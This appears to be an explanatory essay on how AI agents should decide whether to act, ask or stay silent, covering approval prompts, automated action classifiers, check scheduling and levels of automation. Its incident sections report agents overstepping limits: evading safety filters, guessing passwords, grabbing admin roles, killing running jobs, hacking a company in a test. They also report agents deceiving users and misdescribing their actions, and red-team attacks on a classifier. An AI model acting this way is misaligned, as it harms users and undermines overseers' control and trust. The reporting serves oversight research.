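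Many developers would like agents to ask fewer questions, at better-chosen points. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. In the larger survey, 65% of the developers wanted the agent to ask before any change to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to ask when the instructions were ambiguous. In the calendar example, the user could approve "move the supplier call to two o'clock and tell the supplier" once, and the assistant would open the calendar and draft the message without further prompts. It would ask again if two o'clock was taken and making room meant cancelling another meeting.

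### Serious harm under manual and automated review

Approval prompts matter only if they prevent harm, so Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

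Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The rate was lower with automated review at every severity level the company tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the article does not report how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each group. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with automated review. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the automated ones. Automated review would look worse whenever the systems flagged automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if, for example, a blocked command was itself a reason to flag a session.

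Users also chose which arrangement to use, because automated review was optional at the time. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, where mistakes do more damage. Others may have had manual approval switched on but written rules so broad that the harmful command ran without a prompt and nobody reviewed it. The comparison may still be right about which arrangement is safer, and it fits the result of the planted commands, but it can't show how much harm either arrangement prevents. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

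### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent takes initiative when it does something the user didn't ask for, even as part of a task they did ask for. Developers now describe such actions in *system cards*, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks the model went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, including by taking or attempting actions that nobody had requested. The absolute rates were low. The highest was about a quarter of a percent, in simulations based on real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At that rate, a team that delegates 400 tasks a week would see about one case a week.

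Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes similar behaviour. During internal use, the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. An early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out. Such attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored. They were aimed at finishing the user's task, with no sign of a separate goal.

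These two figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that one company's model oversteps 25 times as often as the other's. OpenAI's figure is a share of tasks, while Anthropic's is a share of single responses, and a task may need dozens of responses. If a task took 50 responses, a rate of 0.01% per response would affect about 0.5% of tasks. The companies also looked for different things.

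Besides the report that nearly went public, Anthropic's automated check stopped other risky actions inside the company. Claude once tried to shut down processes on a large scale and delete running jobs, which would have destroyed work on hundreds of processors. In another case, someone asked it to set up permission to read billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Each action served the task in some way, so a user who checked only whether it helped might have approved it.

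Newer models may overstep less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests, the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. However, users may not encounter the problem less often, since they may also give a more reliable agent longer tasks and more access.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, which tests advanced AI models, found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, including 21 in Anthropic's system cards. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. The collection therefore reflects which companies publish details and provides almost no evidence about whose agents overstep most. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much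 worse incidents.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent also did something deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. An approval prompt gives users little protection against an agent that misdescribes its own actions. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case, because none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. However, such a collection would probably miss an incident in which an agent did erase the evidence.

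Someone also has to act on what the monitoring shows. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they even logged or audited what their agents did.

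## A decision rule for acting, asking or staying silent

An assistant that notices a clash in someone's calendar can move a meeting, ask about it or say nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the person is to want the change and how bad a wrong guess would be. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) combines these two factors in a rule that researchers still build on for AI agents. With one addition, the rule also shows how much less useful an approval prompt is when people don't read it.

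### Comparing the three options

Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, illustrated the rule with LookOut, a program that worked alongside the company's email and calendar software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to check the calendar or schedule a meeting. When the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. When it was in the middle range, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. When it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct before saving.

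Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected value of each option is its average result over many similar cases:

*expected value = p × value if wanted + (1 − p) × value if unwanted*

The assistant should choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose it is comparing a bolder option with a more cautious one, such as acting with staying silent. If the user wants the action, the bolder option brings an extra benefit *B*. If not, it does extra harm *H*. The two options are equally good when

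*p × B = (1 − p) × H*, so *p = H ÷ (H + B)*

Above this threshold, the bolder option is better. If an unwanted action does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the assistant should prefer acting to silence only when *p* is above 0.80. The same formula gives the thresholds between silence and asking, and between asking and acting.

Horvitz notes that the threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm. It falls when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the program fails to help. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds themselves. The program also waited longer to make an offer after a long message, because users took longer to read it before turning to their calendars.

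Horvitz does not compare people working with and without LookOut, so the paper supports the logic of the rule but does not show that the rule helped anyone. LookOut's most independent action was also mild, since it changed nothing until the user saved the appointment.

### An invented example

Suppose the calendar assistant is considering whether to move the supplier call. These values are invented, and can be read as minutes of the worker's time saved or lost:

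| Option | If the worker wants the call moved | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −40 |
| Ask | +8 | −1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

An unwanted move costs 40 minutes of apologies and rearranging. Asking saves a little less than acting, because the worker has to read the question and answer it. If the worker always answers correctly, the expected values are:

*act: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40*

*ask: 8p − 1(1 − p) = 9p − 1*

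Asking beats silence when 9*p* − 1 is greater than zero, which means *p* is above 1/9 (about 0.11). Acting beats asking when 50*p* − 40 is greater than 9*p* − 1, which means *p* is above 39/41 (about 0.95). Between these thresholds, the assistant should ask.

Now suppose the worker can undo an unwanted move, so that it costs only 5 minutes. The expected value of acting becomes 15*p* − 5, and acting beats asking when *p* is above 4/6, or about 0.67. The assistant can therefore act much more often, but the threshold for asking stays at 0.11, so it should stay silent in the same cases as before.

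### When nobody considers the answer

A question is useful because the answer might change what the assistant does. If *p* is 0.90 and an unwanted move loses the worker 40 minutes, acting at once gains 5 minutes on average. With a free and reliable answer, the assistant would move the call only when the worker wanted it and gain 9 minutes on average, so the answer is worth 4 minutes. Asking takes 1.9 minutes of the worker's time on average, so it is still worthwhile.

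*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a method for AI agents. A language model predicts the possible answers to a question and how much each would improve its decision. It asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of research on assistants that take initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) state that a question has no value as information if no answer would change the assistant's beliefs, its permission to act or the value of its options.

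An approval prompt comes close to this when the user approves almost everything. Suppose the worker approves every wanted move but catches only 13.6% of unwanted ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected a planted dangerous command. The other 86.4% go ahead at full cost. If the worker doesn't want the move, asking is now worth

*0.136 × (−1) + 0.864 × (−40) ≈ −34.7*

and its expected value overall is

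*8p − 34.7(1 − p) = 42.7p − 34.7*

Asking is better than silence only when *p* is above 0.81, but acting is better than asking whenever *p* is above 0.73, so asking is never the best option. Acting and silence are equally good when *p* is 0.80. The assistant should stay silent below that value and act above it.

If the user can undo a move, an unwanted one loses them 5 minutes, and asking about one loses them about 4.5. Asking beats silence only when the probability that the user wants the move is above 0.36, but acting already beats asking above 0.21, so asking is again never best. The assistant should act when the probability is above 0.33 and otherwise stay silent.

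The table adds a worker who catches half of the unwanted requests:

| Cost of an unwanted move | Unwanted requests caught | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | All | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
| 40 minutes | 50% | Below 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.91 | Above 0.91 |
| 40 minutes | 13.6% | Below 0.80 | Never | Above 0.80 |
| 5 minutes | All | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.67 | Above 0.67 |
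| 5 minutes | 50% | Below 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.50 | Above 0.50 |
| 5 minutes | 13.6% | Below 0.33 | Never | Above 0.33 |

Approval from an inattentive worker carries very little information. If *p* was 0.50 before the question, a "yes" raises it only to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.864), or about 0.54, far below the 0.80 the assistant would need to act without asking.

The worker doesn't have to be very attentive for asking to be worthwhile. In this example, asking is the best option for some values of *p* once the worker catches more than about 21% of unwanted requests, or 25% when they can undo the move. These minimums depend heavily on the assumption that asking takes two minutes when the worker wants the move. If it took one minute, the minimum in the 40-minute case would fall to about 10%, and a catch rate of 13.6%, which is too low here, would be enough.

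The rule lets the assistant act at a lower probability when the worker is inattentive than when the worker is careful, because the prompt no longer protects an inattentive worker. That is a poor reason to give an assistant more freedom. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating permission as a requirement rather than as one more factor to weigh. The assistant may ask for authority, but it may not take an action that the user has not authorised, however high the action's expected value.

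The 0.33 threshold with undo also needs caution. Just above it, nearly two in three moves would be unwanted, and the average gain would be a few seconds. The threshold also assumes that an unwanted move wastes only 5 minutes, which requires the worker to notice it and undo it. If workers noticed only 13.6% of unwanted moves and each of the rest wasted 40 minutes, the threshold for acting would rise back to about 0.78. However, people may notice a changed calendar more easily than a bad command in a prompt.

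### The cost of losing track

The rule treats each action as if it had no effect on the user's later ability to cope. The out-of-the-loop problem suggests adding a cost *A* for the awareness that a person loses when the assistant acts without asking:

*act: 10p − 40(1 − p) − A*

If the worker's answers are reliable, acting now is better than asking when *p* is above (39 + *A*) ÷ 41, or above (4 + *A*) ÷ 6 with an undo function. Raising *A* from zero to one minute raises the first threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 and the second from 0.67 to 0.83. If *A* is two minutes or more, acting is never better than asking, because it saves only two minutes even when the worker is certain to want the move. The experiments with consent suggest that asking may also reduce awareness. If it does, *A* is the difference between the loss from acting and the loss from asking.

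A rough way to think about *A* is

*A = chance of a later failure that the user must handle × extra time it takes because of this action*

If that chance is one in 100 and the failure takes an extra hour to sort out, *A* is 0.6 minutes. If it takes an extra three hours and 20 minutes, *A* is two minutes, and the assistant should never act unasked.

Nobody yet knows which of these is closer to the truth. The pooled experiments show only the direction of the effect, and most were too short to show how it builds up over years of use. Even the direction is uncertain for experienced people, since awareness scores rose with automation among the nuclear crews at Halden.

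Developers also cannot rely on asking users whether they are keeping up. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people who oversaw a coding agent ran tests and inspected results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. Confidence and activity would therefore be poor substitutes for measuring awareness.

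One user's inattention could also harm others. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that if developers train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals teach the agents the wrong behavior. A usable estimate of *A* would probably require months of ordinary work with assistants that randomly act or ask, followed by a staged failure.

### Three assumptions behind the thresholds

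The thresholds assume that *p* is *calibrated*, meaning that the user wants the action in 80% of the cases to which the assistant assigns a probability of 0.80. Training data can distort calibration. Half of the roughly 1,000 messages used to train LookOut concerned scheduling. If only a tenth of the messages in a real inbox do, a program that assumes an even split will give a probability of 0.90 when the true probability is 0.50. LookOut kept learning from its user's mail, which could have reduced such errors.

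Language models also have calibration problems. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. Stated confidence was useful for ranking cases but needed correction before it could be used as a probability. An agent can also be confident that it can complete a task without knowing whether the user wants it done. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) found that models were poor at identifying people's goals from incomplete and conflicting information. When unsure, they commonly added goals that the person did not have. An assistant that does this would overestimate *p* and act too often.

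An assistant with well-calibrated confidence can still make poor decisions if it applies one threshold to every case. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed AI agents' attempts at simulated household tasks, comparing what happened when the agent continued, quit or handed over to an expert program from the same point. Among cases with a predicted risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, because the expert could still rescue some tasks but not others. Correcting the agents' confidence scores cut their calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

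Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller to predict what each option would achieve. In 300 new tasks, the controller could hand over to a stronger model. It did so less often than a controller that considered only risk (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). These results support Horvitz's full comparison of outcomes over the shortcut of a fixed threshold. Because the controller handed over to a model, they don't show when a person could help.

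The second assumption is that the assistant knows the costs, but researchers usually choose them. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) first sets the cost of one question equal to the value of one correctly identified preference, then tries other ratios. The agent controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) predicts each action's chance of success, interaction cost and risk of a critical error, but combines these predictions with a formula set in advance. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question and acknowledge that this simplifies the real burden on users.

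Even when the penalty for asking is known, the rule can fail if the model's beliefs are poor. Dong and colleagues tested their method in a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, one model scored 5.01 using the method, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, less than the zero it would have scored by asking nothing.

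Finally, the thresholds are based on the assumption that decisions are independent, but each prompt can affect how people treat the next. Near the lower threshold of 0.11, about eight questions in nine concern something the worker doesn't want. Each takes only a minute in the example, but after enough of them the worker could stop reading them. If approval fatigue explains why Anthropic's testers caught less in long sessions, an assistant that applies the rule to each question separately could ask so often that its questions are no longer worth asking.

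Silence affects later decisions too. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant learns from a rejected suggestion but gets no such feedback when it says nothing, so it may never discover that someone wanted help. But an assistant that stays silent now can still speak later, when it knows more. If it notices on Monday that two meetings clash on Thursday at ten, it can wait until Tuesday to see whether the clash has been resolved, but it can't wait until the meetings start.

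### Where to place checks in a long task

Decisions are especially hard to separate when an agent carries out a task in many steps, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. Zhou, Roy and colleagues therefore replace the single decision with a schedule of checks in *When Should Users Check?* (2026). They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents, which mostly ran to the end before anyone checked the result. Seven of the eight disliked this. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

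Their model minimises the total time this takes. For each possible position of the next check, the expected time is

*time to check + chance that every step is right × best time for the rest + chance of an error × average time to find it, fix it, redo the spoiled steps and finish*

The program starts from the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best place for each earlier check. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a 12-step task, and each step takes ten seconds. If the only check is at the end, the agent has to redo eleven steps, which takes 110 seconds. Adding a check after step 4 reduces that to three steps and 30 seconds.

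The best number of checks depends strongly on the agent's accuracy. In simulations of a 16-step task, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of being right, and only one check, at the end, when the chance was 99%. Checks should be further apart when they take longer, and closer together around steps that are especially prone to error.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person supervised all three kinds of task, both with intermediate checks and with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%). Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred them, and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

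The saving came mainly from early errors. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each person supervised six runs with an error and one without. But at the accuracy rates in the model, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks would only slow those down, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller, even with an equally unreliable agent.

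The experiment compared the schedule with only one alternative. In further simulations, Zhou and colleagues tried checks at random points, and the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random policy. For tasks with similar steps, choosing roughly the right number of checks seems to matter more than placing them exactly.

The model also assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check. In the first study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If people miss an error at a check, the agent continues from a faulty step that they now believe is correct. This makes extra checks less useful, just as a prompt is less useful when nobody considers the answer.

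The model counts only time, so it can't distinguish a mistake that takes a minute to redo from one that nobody can reverse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. The calendar assistant can find a free hour, draft a message and send it within seconds. Because these steps are so quick to redo, a schedule based on time alone could put its only check after the supplier has received the message, but the worker needs that check before the assistant sends it.

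## Competing recommendations for AI agents

Scheduled checks are useful only if the person doing them can still recognise a mistake. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi doubt that people who supervise AI agents for long will keep that ability. In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer", and they want developers and employers to keep people mentally engaged. Others have proposed addressing this problem with automatic checks, user-controlled settings, or machines whose intended actions are easier to see.

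### Making people think before they approve

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument from plants to AI agents. Users have their own goal and must also follow the agent's plan, tools and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. People cope by skimming, and the more they skim, the less they practise the judgement they will need when something goes wrong.

Developers could interrupt this habit with deliberate friction. An assistant might ask the worker to choose a new time for the supplier call before it shows its own suggestion, so the suggestion doesn't shape the choice. At a high-stakes step, it might ask what evidence would change the worker's mind. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between aided and unaided work, and have experts regularly do their jobs without AI. Employers would schedule these measures in advance, so the measures wouldn't depend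 on tired reviewers noticing their attention has slipped.

The paper also suggests planting known errors, or *canaries*, in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's dangerous command was such a test. Ten canaries would usually distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one. Someone who catches 90% of errors has about a 93% chance of catching at least eight of the ten, while someone who catches half has about a 5% chance. But an employer who plants one canary in every 100 prompts would need 1,000 prompts to plant ten. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on it without supervising any better.

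One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That makes agents harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. In the Idaho experiment, participants ran a mock chemical plant at four levels of automation on each of four days. After a fault, the plant spent an average of 15.1 seconds outside its limits on the first day and 8.1 seconds on the last, so people can improve while using automation for most of the day. The participants also ran the plant by hand for twenty minutes each day, so their improvement is consistent with the case for rotation.

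The evidence that supervising agents erodes ability is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of their own fading attention, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether people get worse at catching an agent's mistakes over months of supervising it. The paper also does not test its remedies together. Friction uses up some of the time an agent saves. If an assistant saves two minutes on a decision, but the worker first spends one minute writing down their own view, half the time saved is lost. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that adds friction could lose customers to one that does not.

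### Replacing routine approval with an automatic check

Anthropic also believes that people stop reading approval prompts, but concludes that most of the prompts should be removed. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a program called a classifier checks each action before it runs and tries to block those that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own systems. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

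In the experiment with planted commands, the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. Using both would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and users would have had to answer every prompt. Unlike the testers, the check performed as well late in a session as at the start.

An automatic check can look up facts that a person would have to take on trust. For example, Anthropic's check looks up whether a destination is public before the agent sends code there. The signallers in Wales had no such independent source.

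Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the system by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic gave the check more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed these attacks to get past the check, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

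A test of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, is less informative about the check. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models with no permission checks, so the check could have prevented very few attacks.

A check for dangerous actions does not test whether the user wants a harmless one. It would probably let an agent move an internal meeting, which destroys nothing and stays within the company, even if the worker needed that hour for something else. Users may also give agents more to do once they no longer have to approve each step. People missed 910 of the planted commands and the check missed 116, about an eighth as many. If agents had eight times as many chances to do something dangerous, about as many dangerous commands would get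 past the check as got past people.

Users can follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves only if they know beforehand which tasks are high-stakes. The task in which Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site had started as an ordinary upload. Manual approval also returns at a bad moment, when the agent has just tried several actions that the check flagged as dangerous and the user may not have looked at the session for an hour. A summary of what the agent was trying to do would help the user more than another approval prompt.

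On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The data it published in August cover only Claude Code. A damaging email may be harder to recognise than a dangerous command in programming, which often has a distinctive form.

### Letting the user set the level for each task

Users could instead adjust how much a machine does themselves, which is called *adaptable* automation. In *adaptive* automation, the system makes the adjustment, for example when the user's performance drops. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) groups both under "flexible autonomy".

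In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman favour adaptable automation and model it on how people delegate to each other. The supervisor and the machine share a description of the work, divided into tasks and subtasks. The supervisor can then start a detailed plan with a short command, as with a sports team's playbook, but can also specify any part of the plan.

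In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), each act of delegation covers a task, the resources for it and the authority to make decisions about both. Authority can differ from one subtask to the next. Applied to the calendar assistant, the scheme might look like this:

| Subtask | Authority | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the week | Monitor | Comment on the worker's own plan |
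| Choosing a new time for a call | Recommend | Propose times and leave the decision to the worker |
| Writing to a supplier | Approval | Draft the message and send it once the worker agrees |
| Moving an internal meeting | Override | Move it unless the worker steps in |
| Reserving time to prepare | Inform | Reserve the time and report it |
| Correcting a broken video link | Full | Correct it without reporting |

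The worker could also let the assistant use their own calendar freely but require it to ask before booking the shared boardroom. Even "Monitor", the lowest level in the table, allows the assistant to take initiative by commenting without being asked.

Adaptive automation saves the user from making these choices, but it needs a signal for when to change. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists the main candidates: critical events, the operator's performance, physical signals such as brain activity, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these.

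Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe US Air Force experiments in which one person supervised several simulated drones. People analysed images better when the software adjusted the level of automation to their performance than when the level stayed constant. However, the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, so people tended to end up with a lot of automation. The researchers then changed the rules so that the level could fall more easily. In a later experiment with 24 people, performance was not significantly better with these adjustments than with changes made on a timetable. The earlier benefit may therefore have come from changing the level at all rather than from changing it at the right time.

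Another experiment with the same simulator compared this adaptive system with an adaptable one. People who set the level themselves were slightly better at detecting changes in a separate task, but took slightly longer to analyse images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing a level may keep people alert but also give them some extra work.

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues) found that the main difference between the two systems was that extra work. In one experiment, some participants pressed a button to make a tracking task automatic for ten seconds. Each was paired with someone whose automation came on at the same moments but who could not control it. The people with the button did worse than their partners on another task, managing resources, and reported a higher workload. They also reported a higher workload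 than people in a separate experiment whose automation responded to their brain signals, but the two groups did not differ significantly in performance. Pressing a button for every ten seconds of help is an unusually laborious way to delegate, whereas telling an assistant never to move Friday meetings is a single decision that may last all year.

The Idaho experiment compared adaptable automation with fixed levels. Its 16 participants, only four of whom had experience as process operators, could hand over any of four sections of the plant, provided they also handed over the sections before it. These are the average times that the plant spent outside its limits:

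| Arrangement | In the minute after a production change | In the minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Software proposes, person chooses | 6.7 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Adaptable | 2.2 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Fully automatic | 1.0 second | 16.7 seconds |

With adaptable automation, the plant spent 4.5 fewer seconds outside its limits after each production change than with software that proposed actions, but 4.9 more after each fault. A plant with ten changes for every fault would spend less time outside its limits with adaptable automation, but might still be less safe if those seconds mattered much more after a fault. Le Blanc and colleagues found that adaptable automation had no advantage in situation awareness, although participants rated it the least complex of the four versions and said it left them the most spare mental capacity.

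Other results are more favourable. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using ready-made plays, manual control or both. This flexibility improved performance. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of earlier studies, found that adaptive systems reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. It also warns that unexplained or badly timed changes can erode trust and make skills harder to maintain.

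Setting a separate level of automation for each task can cause mistakes. In the drone experiments, people assigned jobs to drones and then rerouted the drones to do them. They were faster when both tasks had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. In a busier version, mixed levels led to mode errors, in which people acted on a false idea of what the automation was doing. The calendar table has six levels of authority, and a worker could easily forget which meetings the assistant may move without asking.

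People may also choose levels of automation for reasons unrelated to the task. Ruff and Calhoun found that highly extraverted participants chose a level at which the automation acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent. Control over the settings doesn't guarantee careful choices either, since many Claude Code users wrote very broad rules. Default limits can help. In Miller's military example, a standing policy requires a human to approve every weapon release, whatever else the supervisor has delegated.

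### Making the machine easier to follow and redirect

Some researchers think designers should stop looking for the right level. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods likened the practice of dividing work between people and machines to a magician's "abracadabra". In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods endorse a report by the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the military. The report recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating how to define levels.

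Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a single scale of automation levels treats very different kinds of work as equivalent, and that it isn't always clear which of two arrangements is higher. They add that levels imply a system does one thing at a time, when it may be doing several, each with a different division of labour. A machine's ability also depends on its surroundings. A household thermostat needs no help in a living room but would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

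Their most important objection is to the idea that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Automating a subtask creates new work in coordinating with the machine. The London signallers were doing this kind of work when they used reminders to steer their software.

Bradshaw and colleagues criticise what Woods calls "strong silent automation", which is capable but communicates poorly. People who work with a machine need to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. A calendar assistant built on this principle might display "Moving the supplier call at noon because it clashes with the budget review" next to a button for choosing another time. The worker could then correct the plan without knowing the assistant's level of automation.

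David Kaber defended levels of automation in an exchange published in 2018. According to his critics Jamieson and Skraaning, he admits that the predictions have been unreliable but thinks levels are useful to designers, and that researchers should refine them rather than discard them without a better alternative. He also points out that the standard for automated driving uses levels.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that researchers shouldn't keep a faulty concept just because they have no replacement. They cite several airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later abandoned them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. These examples show that some practitioners dislike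 the levels, but they don't show how many.

A more substantial criticism is that a scale of automation levels from 1 to 10 leaves important design questions unanswered. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represented them all, and whether a single operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. A company with several AI agents faces similar questions.

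But even when a clear display shows the worker that the assistant will move the call at noon, somebody has to decide whether it may do so without permission if the worker is at lunch. Levels of automation are useful for stating that decision, even if they predict human performance poorly. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves say that designers must balance a machine's freedom against its competence.

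Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation usually can't save people mental work if they have to be aware of everything it does. He proposes that the machine report what the person needs to know, given what they delegated. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) reports that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting. Information also has to be noticeable, and the small letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver were easy to miss.

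### How far the older evidence applies to AI agents

All four recommendations draw on research into machines that differ from AI agents in several ways. Plant operators and ships' officers train for years, while many people start using an assistant with no training. This strengthens the warnings about poor checking, because the Berlin volunteers had learned how to test a diagnosis and many still accepted a wrong one. Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that most laboratory participants were students matters less here, because a student with a few hours' training has more in common with a new user of an assistant than with a licensed nuclear operator. For the same reason, the nuclear crews' good results are weak evidence that casual users would do as well.

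The warning about lost skill applies less to people who never had it, but they can't take over from the agent either. Expertise also depends on the task. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced developers who rely too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language. Most office workers know better than any assistant which of their meetings matter more.

Time pressure is usually lower in office work. A supervisor can leave a spreadsheet half-finished while working out what is wrong, whereas a ferry keeps moving. The older warnings about slow takeovers therefore apply less strongly to tasks that people can pause and undo, but they still apply fully when an agent sends messages, spends money or deletes data.

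Late discovery may be a bigger problem than slow reaction. A plant that goes outside its limits usually sets off an alarm, but no sensor can detect a wrong figure in a report. Suppose an agent enters such a figure on Monday. Correcting it that day takes one minute. If six colleagues have used it by Friday and each needs half an hour to redo their work, fixing the mistake takes three hours. An undo button helps only if someone notices the error before others rely on it, so the warnings about missed errors apply at least as strongly as before.

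Most older systems also have a fixed job. The railway software only sets routes, so a signaller can learn over the years where it tends to choose badly. An agent may answer mail, write code and order supplies in one afternoon, and its developer may replace the underlying model the next day. These differences strengthen the warnings about mode confusion and misplaced trust, and they make failure training harder. The Berlin experiments suggested that trainees need to see each main function fail, but nobody can list every function of an agent that accepts any request.

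Agents have an advantage over older machines because they can explain their actions in ordinary language. A user can ask why the agent moved a meeting, much as a captain can question the officer on watch. If the answers were accurate, the warnings about silent automation would apply less to agents, but agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they have done.

The pattern of errors has mixed effects too. Control-room automation may work for years without a serious failure, so operators have little reason to expect one. An agent that makes mistakes every week often reminds its users to check. That weakens the warning about complacency, since an early failure kept the Berlin volunteers careful. But an agent's errors are varied and often plausible, which strengthens the warning about automation bias. As in Berlin, experience of one kind of error may not help with another, so a user who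 has learned to spot invented references may still overlook a wrong date.

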